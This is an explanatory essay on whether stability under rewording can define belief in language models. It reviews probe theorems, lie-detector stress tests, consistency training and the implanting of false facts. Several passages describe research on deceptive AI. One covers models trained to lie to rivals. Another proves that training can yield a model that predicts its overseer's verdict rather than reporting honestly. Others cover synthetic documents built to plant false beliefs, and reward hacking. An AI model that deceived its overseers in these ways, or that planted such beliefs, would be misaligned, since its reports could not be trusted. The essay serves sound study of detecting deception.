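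The other theorem covers imperfect probes, too. Take any probe and any list of answers we would like it to give. Where the probe already gives the answer on our list, leave its probabilities alone. Where it doesn't, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives every answer on the list, and its loss is the same as before. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair adds up to 0.1 more than 1 and the second to 0.1 less, so the squared error is the same. For the confidence term, Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version,

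min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

because the original treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. The corrected term is 0.01 for both pairs.

Both theorems concern negation, but they carry over to paraphrase if h depends only on the proposition. If each question has several wordings, we can add to the loss a penalty equal to the variance of p⁺ across the wordings plus the variance of p⁻. When h depends only on the proposition, every wording gets the same p⁺ and p⁻, so both variances are zero and so is the total loss. The theorem about perfect probes therefore still holds for every yes-or-no function of the proposition. It fails for functions of the text such as "has an even number of letters", because their values differ between wordings and the penalty is positive.

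For imperfect probes, we have to flip all the wordings of a proposition together, according to the probe's average answer. Replacing p with 1 − p doesn't change a variance, so the loss again stays the same. The paraphrase penalty therefore cuts 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and no further, as we would expect from the counting argument.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can compute them. Experiments are needed to determine which probe a search finds in practice.

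### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on older models, DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) and two versions of Google's T5. In one, they gave Chinchilla film reviews and tested whether probes could detect if each review was positive or negative. Adding a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt reduced the accuracy of the unsupervised methods to 50%, no better than guessing. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest differences between activations, detected which word had been added instead. So did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point.

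A paraphrase penalty could fix this problem. "Banana" and "Shed" make no difference to the review, so if both words appeared among the wordings of each question, a probe that relied on them would have a high loss.

Another experiment is harder to answer. The team added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. A paraphrase penalty wouldn't prevent this, because any faithful rewording of the prompt would keep her opinion. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the answer at the end of the prompt, and not her opinion as such.

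That explanation doesn't account for a third version, in which the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text but described her as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods stayed accurate. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also more resistant to explicit opinions, and clearly followed Alice only when the prompt repeated her view several times.

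In spring 2023, a team led from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the paraphrase penalty on models that Mallen and Belrose (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, 2023) had trained to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. The team trained the probes on easy questions in prompts where the models were truthful, then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to harder questions in prompts containing Bob's name. The best settings averaged an AUROC of 0.648, against 0.611 for the earlier method without the penalty. But those settings also dropped the negation rule, and the team concluded only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

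### Adding more logic

We could add rules beyond the one for negation. Suppose a score must be 1 for "A and B" exactly when it is 1 for both A and B, and 1 for "A or B" exactly when it is 1 for at least one of them. These rules still don't single out belief. Pick any possible world w, such as one where Lisbon is the capital of Spain, and let b(x) be 1 if x is true in w and 0 if it isn't. This score follows every rule, because "A and B" is true in w exactly when A and B both are, and the other rules hold in the same way. The rules determine the labels of compound sentences from the labels of simple ones, but they allow any labels for logically independent simple sentences. For 1,000 such sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

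Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection to contrast-consistent search before Farquhar and colleagues proved their theorems. When Herrmann and Levinstein returned to the objection, they named truth at some other possible world as one of the rivals.

Popular opinion is a less consistent rival, because majorities can break the rule for "and". Suppose Ana accepts both A and B, Ben accepts only A, and Carla accepts only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but only Ana accepts "A and B". However, the share of people who accept a claim obeys the rules of probability, as long as each person is consistent. Here the shares are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for "A and B", so the share for "A or B" should be 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and all three people do accept it. A score that measured the share of people who would accept a claim could therefore be as coherent as any credence.

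The same is true of a single character with consistent opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to make future methods fail too, because any rule that holds for beliefs in general will also hold for a model's representation of someone else's beliefs.

### Is belief the most prominent candidate?

A defender of the definition can accept that many features would pass the test but argue that belief will be the most prominent or the simplest of them. Truth is useful for so many tasks that a model might well represent it more strongly than an astrologer's opinions.

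Some results fit this reply. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed a successor to contrast-consistent search. It looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems, it did about as well as training on human labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports good results with even simpler methods, but warns that they may fail where people's beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong.

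In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test questions make these methods look better than they are, because the questions rarely contain anything more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. With comments from a news site, they picked up toxicity when the prompt was about something else. Combining several probes only partly helped.

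Prominence therefore depends on which texts the tester uses. Simplicity isn't a more reliable guide, because checking whether two words match is simpler than judging a film review.

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss Collin Burns's suggestion that only a few features will behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. They doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate about 1,000 candidates (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the main difficulty may be that we would already need to know which answers match the model's own beliefs, rather than the length of the list.

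### Can accuracy narrow the field?

We know, or can safely assume, what a capable model believes about many settled questions. Requiring a candidate to be right about these rules out the flat-earther's opinions. Mallen and Belrose's experiments give this approach some support. Probes trained on correct labels could recover the right answer in Bob's prompts, where the model itself gave a wrong one, so they had found something other than what the model was about to say. They could do this even on problems harder than those in the training set.

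But suppose we know the truth about 900 of the 1,000 propositions. If a labelling must be right about those 900, 2¹⁰⁰ labellings remain, and they differ only on the 100 open questions, where we most want to know what the model believes. Most of these labellings are arbitrary, and nothing would lead a model to represent them. A few are natural, such as what experts accept or what a fact-checker would approve. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

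Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training. Suppose an engineer rewards a model for saying correctly whether pieces of code work. A model that reports its own best guess and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will give the same answers as long as the engineer is right. They will give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If a training method doesn't favor one equally capable model over another, it may produce either one, even if every verdict during training was correct. And if the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the model that predicts the engineer earns the most reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. The same ambiguity applies to a probe trained on human labels.

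Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this ambiguity in a simple game. A prompt gives a model a secret, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to detect the secret in conversations with allies. In those conversations the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so we can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned. With a rival the two answers are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

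In a Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006, meaning it ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test cases. Although this second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, its score shows that the activations still contained the truth. In a Llama model, two probes that were both perfect with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

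Rewording wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the two answers agree in a conversation with an ally however it is worded. The tester has to find cases where the answers differ. Even then, a successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief, because the prompt in this game states the secret.

### Testing the rivals one at a time

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built sets of questions in which truth conflicts with a particular rival. In one set, earlier examples make the false answer more likely as the next text. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the last, only the false answer follows instructions. For example, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

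They also tested whether probes could tell true answers from false ones when the model was playing someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The table gives the AUROC of three existing probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| How the probe learned | Fact-denying characters | Truth against likelihood | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against instructions |
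|---|---|---|---|---|
| From simple true and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| From honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| From replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| From simple statements, plus questions where the instructions required a false answer | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes had apparently learned, in part, whether an answer followed instructions. Training examples that separated truth from obedience largely fixed this, which is good evidence that researchers can eliminate a rival they have thought of, though they may not think of every rival. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three rival tests but scored only 0.171 with the fact-denying characters, so some other rival must have caused the low score.

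Belief and truth also never conflict in these data. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect departures from the model's normal beliefs, and they dropped every question its ordinary assistant got wrong. A probe that tracked expert opinion, regardless of what this model believes, could have done equally well.

### Does the model use the feature?

A more direct way to choose between candidates is to edit the activations and see what changes. This rules out information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A rival candidate can still pass if the model uses it for something else. For example, a model needs to represent what most people accept to forecast a survey, and what astrologers say to play an astrologer.

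Researchers therefore have to test the edit on tasks where a belief and its rivals would have different effects. For example, they could push the activations for the popular myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds towards "true", then ask the model to predict how many people believe the myth and to plan a week of training for a goldfish. If the feature represents popularity, the forecast should rise and the plan should stay the same. If it represents the model's belief, the plan should change, perhaps to say that training is pointless, and the forecast should change much less. A feature that passed such tests across many subjects, and also stayed the same under rewording, would be a strong candidate for belief, though its invariance would be only a small part of the evidence.

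### How much can wording explain?

That part is still worth having, because invariance limits how far wording can account for the differences between a model's scores. Suppose a score s gives 0.9 to x, "A viper is a vertebrate", and 0.3 to y, "Squids belong to the vertebrates". The sentences differ in both content and form. Let y′ be "A squid is a vertebrate", which makes the same claim as y in the form of x. Then

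s(x) − s(y) = [s(x) − s(y′)] + [s(y′) − s(y)].

The last bracket compares two wordings of one claim. If rewording changes the score by at most ε, this bracket can't be larger than ε in either direction, so

|s(x) − s(y′)| ≥ |s(x) − s(y)| − ε.

Here ε limits the total change between any two wordings. If ε is 0.05, at least 0.55 of the 0.6 gap remains when the two claims have the same form. If ε is 0.4, at least 0.2 remains.

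The bound covers only the kinds of rewording that testers have tried. The word "viper" appears in nearly every English version of the claim, so a score that depended only on that word could pass an English-only test. Testers also try a limited number of wordings, so the largest change they see may be smaller than the largest possible one.

Even a score that depends almost entirely on content can be a poor guide to truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a system in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Rewording a description without changing its meaning lowered the score only 2.1% as much as replacing it with a description of a different activation, and the right description scored higher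 than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But an accurate description scored higher than the same description with one false claim in it only 60.2% of the time, in a test of 35 cases where guessing would be right half the time.

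## Does training a model to be consistent give it a belief?

If a model calls vipers vertebrates under some wordings and denies it under others, researchers can train it until it gives the same answer every time. If belief were just stability under rewording, this training would give the model a belief, whichever answer it settled on. Two kinds of experiment test this idea. In one, researchers train models to answer consistently and look at what else changes. In the other, they get a model to accept a false claim and check how much the claim affects its other behavior.

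### Training a model to agree with itself

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested consistency training as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They paired each plain question with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer, and tried two ways of training a model to respond to both versions alike.

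The first method holds the answer constant. The team recorded the model's own reply to the plain question and trained it to give that reply when the user's opinion was present. The second holds the activations constant. For the final tokens that the two prompts share, it minimises the average over tokens and layers of

‖h_new(question with opinion) − h_old(plain question)‖²,

where h_old is the activation before training and h_new the activation during it.

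Before training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time. This rose to 79.5% with the first method and 80.1% with the second, and accuracy on plain questions also rose slightly. But the two methods changed the model in different ways. In a smaller Gemma model, training the answers to match moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. Someone who defines belief by invariance therefore has to choose between answers and internal states, because training one to be stable can make the other less stable.

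Neither method checks whether the model's original answer was right. If a model wrongly says that sound travels through a vacuum, the training teaches it to keep saying so whatever the user thinks. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the original model had behaved safely.

### How agreement can spread an error

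Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, train a model to give matching answers in different languages. Their method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), doesn't need to know which answers are right. With perfect translation between English and Swahili, it aims for these probabilities:

new P_English(answer) ∝ P_English(answer) × P_Swahili(answer)^β₁,

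new P_Swahili(answer) ∝ P_Swahili(answer) × P_English(answer)^β₂.

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A small β₁ keeps the English answers close to what they were, and a small β₂ does the same for the Swahili answers.

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Swahili, so the odds are 1.5 and 0.25. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the new odds in both languages are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 0.27. The model is now perfectly consistent, but its English answer has changed from right to wrong.

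If β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 10, the probability of the right answer becomes 57% in English and 94% in Swahili, so the model favours it in both languages. Liu and colleagues count this as consistent because their definition allows a model's confidence to differ between languages. It fails the strict criterion, b(t(x)) = b(x), which requires the same confidence in both.

Researchers tried three settings on exam-style questions in English and Swahili. The consistency score, which compares how the model ranks the possible answers in each language, was 49.4 before training.

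| Language kept closer to its original answers | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| English | 56.6 | Almost none | +4.2 points |

The setting with the highest consistency reduced accuracy the most. Swahili was an extreme choice, since most of the models score barely above chance in it. When the team trained Qwen2.5 14B on 12 languages with more training text than Swahili, consistency rose from 68.6 to 79.2, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points in English and by an average of 9.6 points in the others.

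Training a model to give the same answer across languages can improve its accuracy because models tend to assign lower probabilities to their answers when they are wrong. The method multiplies the probabilities from each language, so a high-probability answer in one language outweighs a low-probability answer in another. An earlier method lacks this advantage because it uses majority voting, training the model on whichever answer it gives in most languages. It made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more consistent, but lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 in the other languages.

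DCO also affected subjects that the training never covered. After training on 390 questions about microeconomics, Qwen2.5 14B was 10.9 points more consistent on anatomy. The training probably changed how the model turns what it has already learned into answers in each language, since economics questions are unlikely to have given it new beliefs about anatomy.

### When agreement depends on the format

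von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four training methods on nearly 59,000 facts in 12 languages. The training questions were multiple-choice. The researchers then tested the models on new multiple-choice questions and on questions that offered no options, so the model had to produce the answer itself. The table shows the changes for Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points.

| Training method | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, other languages |
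|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, each language separately | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Following the model's English answers | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reward for correct answers across languages | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

DCO produced the most agreement on multiple-choice questions but almost no improvement on free-form ones. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that it mostly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which is little help when there are no options to choose from. The model could recognise an answer more easily than produce it. DCO did improve free-form answers in OLMo 2 7B, a model trained mainly on English, by 6.3 points in the trained languages. But the share of facts that OLMo got right in every language rose by 4.7 points, while the share it got consistently wrong rose by 2.6, so more than a third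 of the new agreement was on wrong answers.

The method in the last row rewards correct answers rather than agreement itself. The model answers each question in all 12 languages. It earns 1 point for each right answer, 0 for a wrong option, and −0.5 for an answer that isn't among the options, plus a bonus point if all 12 are right. Answering correctly in every language therefore earns 13 points and choosing the same wrong option in every language earns 0, whereas the two scores would be equal under a reward for agreement alone.

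Part of the improvement may come from better access to facts the model had already learned. On one Spanish question, before the training, the OLMo model ranked "London" highly in its later layers but failed to produce "Londres". After the training, "Londres" ranked above "London". The training may have made it easier for the model to express in Spanish something it already knew.

### Implanting a false fact

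Training a model to give the same answer across different wordings can leave it with a stable wrong answer. Whether that answer is a false belief or a habit of speech depends on what else it affects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using 24 implanted facts, which are false claims that researchers get a model to treat as true. The claims covered four levels of plausibility.

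| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Recent, before the model's training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the training data end | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

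For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then tried three ways of implanting the fact in Llama 3.3 70B.

1. **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the team used whichever worked best.
2. **Direct editing.** An algorithm changed the weights at one layer so that a subject became linked to a new claim, such as cakes to 450°F instead of 350°F.
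3. **Training on synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented texts came to about 20 million tokens per fact.

The tests of generality used tasks that never stated the fact. A model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Prompting and document training made the model use the implanted facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. Direct editing often changed one detail without affecting the rest.

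The robustness tests showed a difference between prompting and document training. In one test, the model received an instruction saying that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". The model with the Kansas claim in its prompt correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, but the model trained on documents still said that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. Most of the trained beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

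Longer reasoning made little difference. In a test with Qwen3 32B, the trained models changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. One model's reasoning included the usual recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

When Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions. But when a false answer would cause real harm, it gave that answer much less often than the document-trained models did for subtle and recent facts, much as people who are only pretending tend to stop when it matters.

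The team also tested whether the model's internal representations of implanted claims resembled those of real knowledge. An ordinary truth probe usually classified implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, after both prompting and document training. The probe therefore did not detect much of the difference between the two methods that scrutiny had revealed.

A stricter test used 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, with probes trained specifically to tell them apart. Each probe was tested on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked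 up traces of that.

### Paraphrases and varied documents

A model's claims can pass a demanding invariance test, stability under translation, without being beliefs that last under scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about the implanted facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Both the prompted and the document-trained models gave the same share of false answers as in English, but the prompted models dropped many of their claims when they had to examine their beliefs.

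Another experiment comes close to training for invariance directly. The team always used 40,000 texts but changed how varied they were. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the same description, while the most varied set came from many different prompts and covered many kinds of document. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but a large difference on tasks that required the model to apply the fact or reason from it.

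Training on 40,000 paraphrases taught the model what to say when asked about the claim, but it was less effective than training on varied documents at getting the model to use the claim elsewhere. If belief were stability across paraphrases, the paraphrases should have been close to ideal training for it. Some of the advantage of varied documents may come from their content. An article about bakery safety can spell out a consequence of the false temperature that the original description never mentioned, so the model has less to infer. But this also fits the idea that a belief involves connections to other claims, which paraphrases of a single text can't supply.

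Some beliefs stayed divided even after training on varied documents. The model that learned the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The request to find a mistake hinted that the text contained one, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models usually missed the error when the implanted fact was more plausible. On Elga and Rayo's account, the model would need one row in its access table for solving problems and another for criticising texts.

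### Could a wider set of changes save the definition?

A defender of the definition can reply that these tests only add invariances. A believer should rely on the same law of gravity when it solves a problem, criticises a text or argues with a sceptic. On this view, the original T contained too few changes and should also include changes of task.

But changing the task changes what the text says. "How much do bakeries spend on ovens?" is not a rewording of "Cakes bake at 450°F", and it should get a different answer. The belief behind the answers has to stay the same, as in Smolin and Wilder's tests of bets and forecasts, and each task needs a rule for how that belief should affect the answer.

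For the law of gravity, some of these rules come from physics. If the force falls off as 1/rⁿ, then doubling the distance r multiplies the force by 2⁻ⁿ, and for circular orbits, the square of the length of a planet's year grows as r^(n+1).

| Task | If n = 2 | If n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the force at twice the distance | 1/4 as strong | 1/8 as strong |
| Find the year of a planet four times as far from its star | 8 times as long | 16 times as long |
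| Judge a text that states an inverse-cube law | It is wrong | It is right |

This is a useful test, and a model can fail it. For example, a model fails if it uses n = 3 for the force and n = 2 when it judges the text, because its answers don't all come from a single n. The wider criterion therefore has content in at least some cases.

Turning the test into a definition is harder, because the rules depend on what else the model believes. Slocum and colleagues point out that an inverse-cube law might change the length of Earth's year, or some other mechanism might preserve it. A model that accepted both the law and such a mechanism would keep answering 365 days, and that answer would be consistent with its beliefs. A tester who didn't know that the model accepted the mechanism would wrongly conclude that it didn't accept the law.

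We also can't require a believer to draw every consequence of a belief. Many people who know that gravity follows an inverse-square law couldn't work out the length of a distant planet's year. That requirement would rule out ordinary beliefs, as coarse propositions did. If we require only the consequences a believer would normally draw, we are already using the idea of a believer to choose the tests.

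Resistance to scrutiny is the hardest property to define as an invariance. A belief should survive a baseless objection but give way to strong evidence, so the rule has to specify which challenges are good ones. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the document-trained models gave up many of their false claims. The same kind of search result also made the original model accept false claims it had previously rejected. Labelling each training document as false barely weakened the implanted facts, except for the egregious ones. These models could resist good evidence or accept bad evidence depending on where it appeared, and making them more stable wouldn't by itself make them more reasonable.

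Once the rules cover goals, other beliefs, inference and evidence, they include most of what belief involves on a dispositional theory such as Schwitzgebel's. The definition still uses the word "invariance", but only to mean that one state should produce all the behaviour we expect of a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition states much the same requirement more directly. The wider definition is more plausible than the original because it includes the parts of belief that the original left out.

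### Training on the wider tests

If the wider definition were right, researchers could create beliefs by training models to pass the wider tests. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, did something close to this by training one model, Qwen3 8B, to treat any claim in a labelled slot of its prompt as its own knowledge. An answer counted as belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the slot or the prompt in either its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions about claims not included in the training, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

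They then rewarded the model directly for using the claim without naming its source. On some tests, it then did as well as models that had each been trained on documents about a single fact. It still did worse when a question presupposed the truth or the user pushed back. A separate check for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers found little sign that the model was internally rejecting the claims. Even so, Sutradhar and Roger warn that using one of their measures of belief as a training target makes those measures harder to trust.

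Even under the wider definition, passing a list of tests doesn't establish that a model believes a claim. Any list covers only some of the situations in which a belief should matter, and training can improve the tested answers without changing the rest. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests from Slocum and colleagues to implanted beliefs about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Training on synthetic documents did not prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow when a model learns to hack rewards.
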